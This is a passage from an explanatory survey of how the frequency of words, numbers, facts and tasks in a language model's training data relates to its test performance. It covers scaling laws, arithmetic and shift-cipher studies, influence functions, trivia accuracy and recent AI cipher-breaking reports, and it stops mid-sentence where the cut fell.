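# How Much Training Data in a Language or Skill Produces Competence

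## What is counted, what is tested and how the two are compared

A language model is a program that learns to write, translate, calculate and answer questions by predicting text. Most of that text comes from the web, and it contains far more English than Icelandic and far more mentions of Paris than of a village in the Jura. Models tend to do better on what their training text contains more of. Researchers have measured this tendency by counting how often a word, a fact, a language or a type of problem occurs in the training text and comparing the count with the model's score on a test. How well do such counts predict competence, and do they predict it well enough to replace the test?

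### Pretraining and what comes after it

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Corpora now run to trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six models released with their training data, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens used for four of the models. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning that software generated them.

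Verma (2026), in the handbook *What Broke & Why*, divides post-training, the stage after pretraining, by who or what judges the model. The model can imitate demonstrations, learn from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or attempt tasks that a program checks automatically, for instance by running a unit test on its code. Studies in this field mostly count the pretraining corpus because, according to *K2-Horizon*, pretraining supplies most of the knowledge. These counts leave out any practice in a skill that the model received during post-training.

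### Loss and accuracy

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss there is −ln *p*. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Developers average the loss over many tokens, usually from text the model has not trained on.

Accuracy is the share of test questions that the model gets right. On trivia questions, an answer often counts as right only if it exactly matches one on a list of accepted answers. Loss can fall on a question without any change in accuracy. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 30% while a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the loss falls a great deal, but a model that always gives its most probable answer still gets the question wrong.

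### Six things called "amount of data"

The simplest measure of training data is the total number of tokens. For a human or programming language, the natural measure is the number of tokens in that language, and for a word or a number, it is how many times it appears.

A fact is harder to count, because people can state it in many ways. Researchers usually count co-occurrences instead, meaning cases where two terms appear in the same document or within a few words of each other. For a trivia question such as where Dante was born, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counts the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When the team read a sample of 300 documents counted this way, a third contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and about 40% were irrelevant. Such errors usually make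 the link between count and score look weaker than it is.

Repetition complicates any count of training data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained one set of models on about 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 207 billion, so the models went through it roughly one and a half times. A sentence that occurs once in that corpus was therefore used in training once or twice, depending on its position. Because the training order is public, the team could count what each intermediate version of a model had been trained on.

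A language's share of a corpus also differs from its absolute token count. A language that makes up 0.1% of a corpus has 300 million tokens if the corpus has 300 billion, and 22 billion if it has 22 trillion. The absolute count limits how much there is to learn from, while the share matters because the rest of the corpus competes for the same parameters. Even when both are fixed, performance can depend on how the examples are spaced during training. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted examples of an invented task into ordinary training text, either one at a time or in bunches with long gaps between them, and kept the overall frequency the same. The longer the gaps, the worse the models did on the task. Updates from ordinary text undid what the models had learned from one bunch before the next arrived, especially in small models.

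### The standard scaling law

The best-known formula linking data to performance uses only the first of these measures, total tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to check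 its conclusions. The formula assumes that no token in D is repeated. Later researchers have added terms for repeated text and for text in other languages.

The original constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and traced the errors to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla itself, the three terms come to 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, a loss of about 1.97. With ten times the data, the last term would drop to 0.032 and the loss to 1.93. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token would rise from 13.9% to 14.5%.

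*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the Hoffmann runs well when fitted to all of them, but that its errors grow when researchers fit it to small runs and extrapolate to much larger ones.

### Why average loss does not give a particular skill

The formula represents training data as a single number, D, regardless of content, so a trillion tokens of English news count the same as a trillion tokens of Python. Its output is an average over all tokens, which can hide large changes in rare skills. If one token in 100,000 belongs to some skill, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the model has gone from near ignorance to fair competence at that skill, but this lowers the overall loss by only 0.00004.

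In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens in a validation text while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. For a typical token, the loss stayed flat, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training and then went flat again. These drops came at very different times for different tokens, and together they add up to the smooth curve of average loss.

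In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, one pretraining corpus looked better than another when the team measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code.

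However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews work in which loss tracks ability closely across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This helps a developer who has already chosen a corpus, but it helps much less here, where the question is how changes in the data affect ability.

### Log-linear relations and the long tail

Studies that count particular items often report a log-linear relation between count and score, in which each tenfold increase in the count adds about the same number of points. Suppose a model correctly answers 30% of questions about things mentioned 10 times in its corpus, and each tenfold increase in mentions adds 10 points. It would score 40% at 100 mentions, 50% at 1,000 and 60% at 10,000, so going from 30% to 60% would take 1,000 times as many mentions. Ten extra mentions would add about three points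 for something mentioned 10 times, but almost nothing for something mentioned 10,000 times.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found this log-linear pattern in models that link images and text, where linear improvement required exponentially more data. The pattern can only describe the middle of the range, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and, on a multiple-choice test, rarely falls much below chance.

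The relation requires a lot of data because counts are spread very unevenly. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) states Zipf's law as the rule that the frequency of the k-th most common word falls roughly as 1/k, so the hundredth word appears about a hundredth as often as the first. Real text follows this rule only approximately. If it held exactly in a text with a million distinct words, the ten most common would make up about a fifth of the text, and the rarest 900,000 together about a sixth. Udandarao and colleagues found a similar long tail when they counted 4,029 objects, scenes and actions in collections of captioned images.

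Most of the things one might ask a model about are therefore rare in the corpus, and enlarging it is a poor remedy. A fact with 10 mentions in a 22-trillion-token corpus would need a corpus of 22 quadrillion tokens to reach 10,000 mentions at the same share. A different corpus of similar size does not help much either, because facts that are rare in one web crawl tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that the order of facts by frequency was nearly the same in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

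### Correlation, controlled training and deletion

Most of the evidence is correlational. Researchers take a trained model, count items in its corpus, test the model on them and see whether it does better on the common ones. This method is inexpensive and works on large models, but common items may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being easier or being written about more plainly. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) addresses one version of this problem. Its measure of how closely a corpus matches a test in word frequencies ranked three corpora correctly on eight tests. Because the corpora also differed in genre and filtering, the paper reports this result as an association and adds a test within each corpus, at a fixed number of tokens.

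Controlled training from scratch removes most such doubts. Huang and colleagues invented two tasks that ordinary text would hardly contain. In one, the model had to compare pairs drawn from 100 arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. They mixed examples into a standard corpus at rates from about 1,000 per training batch down to one every ten batches, trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on pairs left out of training. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. Because the researchers set the frequency themselves, any difference between two runs of the same model must come from frequency. The experiment is less realistic, though, because the tasks are artificial and the models are small by current standards.

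Some experiments delete documents from a real corpus and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, removed the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions and trained again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, which also reduced the second model's training overall, so the team looked only at the sampled questions.

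Retraining a large model is expensive. To avoid it, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used a causal diagram and existing data to estimate how much co-occurrence influences a model's answers. They found real effects, but the estimates are reliable only if the diagram is accurate.

### R² and held-out cases

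R² is the share of the variation in results that a fitted formula accounts for. A value of 1 means the formula matches every result exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. Formulas that use the same kind of count can have very different R² values. In *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026), low answer frequency was the strongest predictor of how much a 7-billion-parameter model's preference for correct answers changed over a long stretch of training, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation left over by the other predictors. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an R² of 78% to 79% for a formula that uses counts of short word sequences. But that formula predicts the whole course of learning in much smaller models, which probably includes a rise common to most facts. Such a rise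 is easier to predict than differences in how much each fact rises.

Averaging also raises R². Researchers commonly group items by count (1 to 10 mentions, 10 to 100, and so on) and plot each group's mean score, which hides the scatter within groups. A line can therefore fit the group means almost perfectly and still predict scores on individual questions poorly.

A stricter check is to fit the formula on some cases and predict the rest. The errors depend a good deal on how different the remaining cases are. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested standard curves that convert loss into accuracy, and found errors around four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones. Their own method did better, but it needs the model's test scores from the first fifth of training. A corpus-based forecast must work without any scores from the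 model. Biderman and colleagues suggested counting how often a piece of information occurs in the training data, then using that count to judge whether a model of a given size is likely to recall it. This requires access to the corpus, which the developers of the strongest models generally don't share.

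## Arithmetic and ciphers: common and rare versions of the same task

Multiplying 23 by 18 takes the same steps as multiplying 24 by 18. Shifting every letter of a message 12 places along the alphabet is no harder in principle than shifting it 13 places. Anyone who knows the procedure should do both versions about equally well, however often each appears in print. Factual questions have no such procedure, so it is less surprising that models answer them better when their training text mentions the subject more often. If frequency also matters in arithmetic and ciphers, part of what looks like a general skill depends on which examples the model has seen.

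### The performance gap

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They used GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller relatives with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. All three had trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text, so the researchers could count how often each whole number occurs in it. They then asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples. The first number was always below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50.

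For each first number, the team averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers. They ranked the first numbers by their count in the Pile and compared the two ends of the ranking:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

If a model gets 80% right on the ten most common numbers and 30% on the ten rarest, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that applies the procedure equally well to every number has a gap near zero.

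Multiplying 23 by 18 is no harder than multiplying 24 by 18. The first is 20 × 18 + 3 × 18 = 414, and the second is 20 × 18 + 4 × 18 = 432. But GPT-J-6B's accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23, which is rarer in the Pile, when averaged over all fifty numbers that each was multiplied by.

The table gives GPT-J-6B's results, in percent and percentage points, with 2 and with 16 solved examples in the prompt. For conversions between units of time, the count is how often the number and the unit occur within five words of each other.

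| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 | 84.5 | 43.4 |
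| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A gap of 77.6 points in multiplication means the model got at least 77.6% right on the most common numbers and at most 22.4% on the rarest. More examples in the prompt usually raised accuracy on the conversions, but the gap often grew too, because the common cases gained most. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, the model was nearly perfect on both common and rare numbers.

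### What else differs between common and rare numbers

Razeghi and colleagues paired every first number with the same range of second numbers and used the same wording, so differences in these cannot explain the result. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain it either, since even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

The comparison between common and rare first numbers did not control for their size or roundness. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numerical content of pretraining text. Small and round numbers are also easier to multiply. If the ten most common first numbers were 1 to 10, the average product would be about 140. If the ten rarest were 90 to 99, it would be about 2,400. A person multiplying in their head would also do better on the first set.

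The results partly fit this explanation. Multiplication gets much harder as numbers grow, while addition gets only slightly harder, and multiplication has a much larger gap. Counting the first number together with the answer raises the multiplication gap to 89.9 points, but common answers also tend to be small. Comparing 24 with 23 removes the effect of size, but this is a single pair, and 24 has the advantage of being easy to factor. The team made no causal claim and warned that confounders might remain.

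*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) controls better for the size of the numbers. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the items in lists of 1 to 100 words or characters. In every condition, accuracy correlated more strongly with the frequency of the correct number than with its size. For GPT-4 counting words, the rank correlation was 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. The researchers then compared numbers much more common than their neighbors with the numbers one and two places above and below them, which have the same average size. Accuracy was much higher on the common numbers.

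This rules out size as the explanation, but it does not mean that the models counted common quantities more carefully. In one example, GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 30 letters and also for a list of 29. A model that defaults to a common number when its count is unreliable will be right whenever that number is correct. This raises its score on lists of that length and lowers it on lists of nearby lengths, even if it counts both equally well.

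### When the gap appears

Biderman and colleagues repeated the arithmetic tests on the Pythia models, counting for each intermediate version only the numbers it had met so far. With four solved examples in the prompt, the multiplication gap developed as follows:

| Parameters | Gap after 9% of training | After 45% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
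| 2.8 billion | 12.6 | 34.4 | 66.0 |
| 12 billion | 13.2 | 47.0 | 75.6 |

The team describes a marked change after 45% of training, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show the correlation. The change in the multiplication results looks more gradual, because the gap was already 34 points in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 29 points in the 12-billion-parameter model after 27% of training.

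The smallest models got almost every problem wrong, whether the numbers were common or rare, so there was little room for a gap in accuracy between the two. GPT-J-6B had no gap on decades because it got those problems right regardless of the number. The gap is widest when a model can solve only some of the problems. A small gap therefore doesn't show that small models depend less on frequency, and the gap is hard to interpret without the average accuracy.

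Huang and colleagues offer a reason why easy, common problems come first. They analyzed a simplified network that learns many tasks at once and has room for only a limited number of features, meaning patterns it can use to make predictions. The network keeps the features with the highest value of

u = π × λ

where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much of the task the feature accounts for. A simple task can earn its place despite being rare, while a complicated one, whose λ is spread thinly over many features, needs to be common or needs a larger network. If something similar happens in language models, frequency and difficulty both matter, and a count of frequency alone will misjudge which problems a model learns.

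### Number frequency inside the model

Some recent studies look for traces of number frequency in the models' internal activity. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four corpora and fitted each set of counts with

count(N) ∝ N^α

With α = −1, the number 1,000 occurs a tenth as often as 100. A more negative α means that large numbers are even rarer. The team recorded the internal activity of nine models trained on these corpora for different numbers and projected it onto a line. The lines were compressed, meaning that equal differences took up less space among large numbers than among small ones. Models whose corpora contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed lines, and models with less compressed lines were better at identifying the larger of two numbers. This evidence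 is suggestive at most, because there were only four corpora and they differ in many other ways.

How often a number appears in training data could affect arithmetic errors through how precisely a model represents that number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered numerical values almost perfectly from embeddings, the lists of values with which a model represents each token at the start of processing. The small remaining inaccuracies explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and correcting these inaccuracies reduced the errors. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), which examined 26 numbers in three models, found that common numbers, rather than rare ones, had the more variable representations in the layers it focused on, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85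 between frequency and variability. Common numbers are usually small, so size may explain this pattern as well.

### Frequency as a shortcut

To test causation, researchers need to change the frequencies in the training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, a family of open models, mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about fifteen times the area. A model that picks the name it saw more often therefore gets this question wrong. It would often be right about other pairs, because large countries tend to be mentioned more.

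The team trained models of 163 million parameters from scratch on about 1.1 billion tokens. The training text included sentences that stated correct comparisons. At many points in training, the team fitted a formula to predict which of two countries the model would choose, based on how often each name had appeared in the training text so far, which name came first in the question, and the countries' true areas. They then removed each of these inputs in turn to measure how much worse the predictions became.

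At first, the models chose the country they had met more often. Later they favored a position in the question, and only then, if at all, the correct country. How far they got depended on the share of comparison sentences:

- With none, or with 0.01%, the models never learned the task and stayed with position.
- With 0.1%, the correct answer began to guide their choices after about 2,500 training steps.
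- With 1%, it did so within the first 1,000 steps, and the models skipped the stage of choosing by position.

Evening out how often the countries appeared weakened the early preference for familiar names and helped the models learn the task sooner. This is good evidence that frequency causes the preference, but evening out the counts required selecting different passages, which also changed the topics in the training text. The models may also have memorized some of the answers, because the comparison sentences used the same wording and countries as the test.

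The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text. When comparing countries by area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to choose correctly after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion model after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion models never did. Chan and colleagues also tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, each in two versions, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The familiar name is usually wrong in those versions, so the model was not just showing early knowledge of the subject.

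Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was the one mentioned more often. An evaluator who tested only such pairs would overestimate the models' ability to compare countries.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Hello" becomes "Uryyb". People on online forums use this shift to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. McCoy and colleagues found that these were the three most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text.

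The prompts gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the shift to undo and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2, which lies between two shifts it handled well. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% correctly with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

The team made similar comparisons for other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

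| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Calculate a value | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | Invented variant with a different ending | 13% |

The common formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages contain pairs of numbers that fit it.

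References to alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as references to reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4's accuracy at sorting words differed greatly between the two. For numbers, references to descending order are only about 1.5 times as common as references to ascending order. GPT-4 scored 80% and 82% on those two sorting tasks, so reversing an order is evidently not hard in itself.

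However, the counts only roughly match the scores. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The team suggests that C4 may differ from GPT-4's own training text, which OpenAI has not released. Forum posts use a shift of 13, while articles explaining ciphers tend to use 1 or 3. If a model learns more from each example in the articles, a simple count of examples is the wrong measure.

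### Probable and improbable answers

GPT-4's accuracy also depends on how likely the hidden message is. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

Its mistakes suggest why. One hidden sentence spoke of "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead. Bayes' rule describes the trade-off:

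P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well the answer fits the letters, and the second is how probable the answer is as ordinary text. With perfect decoding, only one answer fits the letters, so the second factor makes no difference. Suppose that "owl" fits the letters nine times as well as "own", but "own" is a thousand times as probable in ordinary English. Then "own" is about 111 times as probable as "owl" overall. The poorer the decoding, the more the output depends on what people usually write. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and it once produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy instead.

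Frequency therefore affects accuracy in two ways. A model decodes a particular cipher more accurately with practice, and it can use its familiarity with ordinary sentences to fill in whatever the decoding leaves uncertain. Counting examples of the cipher measures only the first effect.

### Models trained to reason

GPT-4 had to answer directly in these tests. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems in a long chain of text before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran many of the same tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, and most of the differences between common and rare versions disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

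The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable wording and 47% of those with the least probable.

Because o1 scored near 100% on many tests, the team made some of them harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was again better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded improbable sentences better when the cipher shifted letters by 13 than when it shifted them by 12.

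OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. The model generally used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than for the common versions of those tasks, even where its accuracy on the two versions was almost the same. On the other three tasks, the common and rare versions used about the same number of tokens. A lack of practice can therefore lead to longer reasoning instead of more errors, so a test of whether a reasoning model depends on frequency has to measure token use as well as accuracy.

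### Which documents help a model reason

All the counts so far depend on a guess about what the model learns from. For a multiplication problem, researchers count how often its numbers appear in the training data, but the model may have learned more from pages that multiply other numbers.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) started from answers that two Cohere models had given and looked for the training documents that had made those answers more probable. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters.

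Deleting each document in turn and retraining the model every time would be far too expensive. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. It calculates how the model's parameters would shift if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of the answer:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

L is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L describes how that loss responds to small changes in the parameters. H describes the curvature of the overall training loss around the current parameters, which determines how far they would move if the document were given more weight. f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and ∇f describes how it responds to small changes in the parameters. A positive result means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable.

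The team scored 5 million documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer found | Reasoning questions with the answer found |
|---|---|---|
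| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found answers to individual steps in sampled documents outside the top 500, but those documents had little influence.

The documents that mattered for reasoning often demonstrated a method. For questions about slopes, they included program code and formulas that calculate a slope as (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Such documents were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly did not share helpful documents in this way.

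This weakens the case for counting terms. For the problem (7 − 4) × 7, researchers counting terms would look for 7, 4 and perhaps 21. They would not count a page that subtracts and multiplies different numbers, though it may teach the model more than a page that just mentions 21. Frequency could still matter a great deal, but researchers would need to count demonstrations of the procedure, which are much harder to recognize automatically.

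These results are compatible with the large gaps in GPT-J-6B. Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem that their models solved at least 80% of the time and let the models write out the steps, whereas GPT-J-6B answered directly and got most multiplications wrong. A model may rely on familiar numbers until it has learned a dependable method. The influence scores are approximations that cover only a sample of the pretraining text and leave out later training on instructions. The team acknowledges that the sample could have missed rarer, more influential documents, but considers this unlikely.

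*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) supports the idea that procedures carry over beyond the training examples. It replaced 0.09% of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with 500,000 worked mathematics problems of up to ten steps. The model could then also solve some eleven-step problems, though it did worse than models trained only on this kind of mathematics problem.

### Historical ciphers in 2026

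In autumn 2026, general-purpose models began solving ciphers far harder than those that shift each letter by a known amount. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, describes a coded letter written to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Carter Church, an AI engineer with little knowledge of codebreaking, solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Others used Anthropic's models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped crack most of them since mid-September.

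GPT-6 Astra also broke a message encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. According to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), the user asked only whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a website. GPT-6 Astra chose one, guessed that the hidden text contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row, and wrote programs in Python and C++ that simulated the machine and searched for settings consistent with the guess.

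These messages had no published solutions, so the models could not have been repeating answers from their training text. Solving them takes much more than the skill GPT-4 lacked in 2023, and a model that is weak with rare shifts may still be able to handle unfamiliar messages.

GPT-6 Astra's approach to the Enigma message, writing a program, also avoids much of the earlier problem. A program shifts letters by 12 places as reliably as by 13, however often either shift appears on the web. The model still has to write the program correctly, but programming is very common in training text. Whether the same approach works in a programming language with hardly any public code is a separate question.

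A preference for probable text can also help in breaking ciphers. GPT-4 made mistakes when the hidden sentence was strange, but someone breaking an unknown cipher usually recognizes the right key because it turns nonsense into plausible language. This works for text such as a French military dispatch.

None of this shows that frequency has stopped mattering. The methods involved are well documented. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes another success with messages in the ADFGVX system, which uses a grid to replace each letter with a pair of letters. A list of known keys for that system was already online. People also publicize solutions more readily than failures, so the successes are a selected group. Some ciphers may have remained unsolved mainly because few people had tried. Church told AFP that historians often have more important problems to work on,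 and that AI mostly contributes "persistence".

To measure the effect of frequency, researchers would have to give the same model equally difficult ciphers, some well documented in its training text and others barely mentioned, and record how often it succeeds and how much work it does. They would also have to run the test with and without code execution.

Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because, as The Straits Times reports, less relevant data is available to help solve them. "Data" here may mean the text and context of the messages rather than training data. A short message with no known context can be unsolvable for any codebreaker, since several readings may fit it equally well.

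## Trivia questions and pictured objects: accuracy against number of mentions

A model can correctly name a poet's birthplace only if it saw the answer in training or guesses, since it can't calculate the answer as it could the product of two numbers. Trivia questions therefore measure fairly directly how much each additional mention improves accuracy.

### Counting the documents behind a question

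Kandpal and colleagues first used entity linking, in which software identifies the person, place or thing that each name in a text refers to. It links "Dante" and "Alighieri" to the same entry, for example, and links mentions of two different cities called Florence to separate entries. The team ran the software on 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

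They linked the questions and answers of two trivia collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, in the same way. If a question had several accepted answers, they used the entity that appeared most often among them. If the question itself named several entities, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, the count is the number of documents on both Dante's list and Florence's.

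This count overstates how often the corpus gives the answer. Only a third of the documents the team checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, so a question with 10 counted documents may have about three that state the fact. The team also dropped every question with a count of zero, because a linking error was the most likely cause. The results therefore don't cover facts that the corpus never mentions.

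The main tests used two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, with four solved examples in the prompt. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

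Each of these percentages is an average over at least 500 questions, so the count is a much poorer guide to any single question.

### Are rare facts simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure subjects are difficult for reasons unrelated to training. They used Natural Questions, for which five people had answered the same questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and compared one person's answer with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of what the models did. The team suggests that questions about rare subjects tend to be simpler and that the articles are shorter.

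This makes confusing wording an unlikely explanation. But the people could read the text, so the comparison shows only that the answers to questions about rare facts are easy to find on a page. Those facts could still be harder to memorize.

The team also tried counting only documents that mention the question's entity, or only those that mention the answer's. Overall, accuracy rose with each count. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy, so thousands of pages about Dante help little if hardly any of them mention Florence.

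Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar pattern using the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity. For obscure entities, with pages in at most five languages, models could give the name 30% of the time and the founding or opening year 26% of the time. For prominent ones, with pages in 16 or more languages, the figures were 73% and 47%. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts may name a famous bridge while few say when it opened.

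Shared names are a further problem when counting mentions, because a search for one adds up mentions of several different people. Li also asked models about 345 computer scientists. After allowing for citation counts, average recognition was 45% for people with distinctive names and 23% for people with common East Asian names.

### Deleting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues grouped TriviaQA questions into tenfold bands by number of relevant training documents, sampled 100 questions from each band, and deleted the relevant documents for all the sampled questions at once. The retrained model lost accuracy mainly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The original model already did poorly on the others, so there was little accuracy to lose.

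Because the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, looking only at the sampled questions does not separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of shorter training. A third model, trained after removing a random 30% of the corpus, would have done that. The shorter training probably explains only a small part of the drop, though. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in mentions, as it did for BLOOM-176B, then losing 30% of all mentions costs

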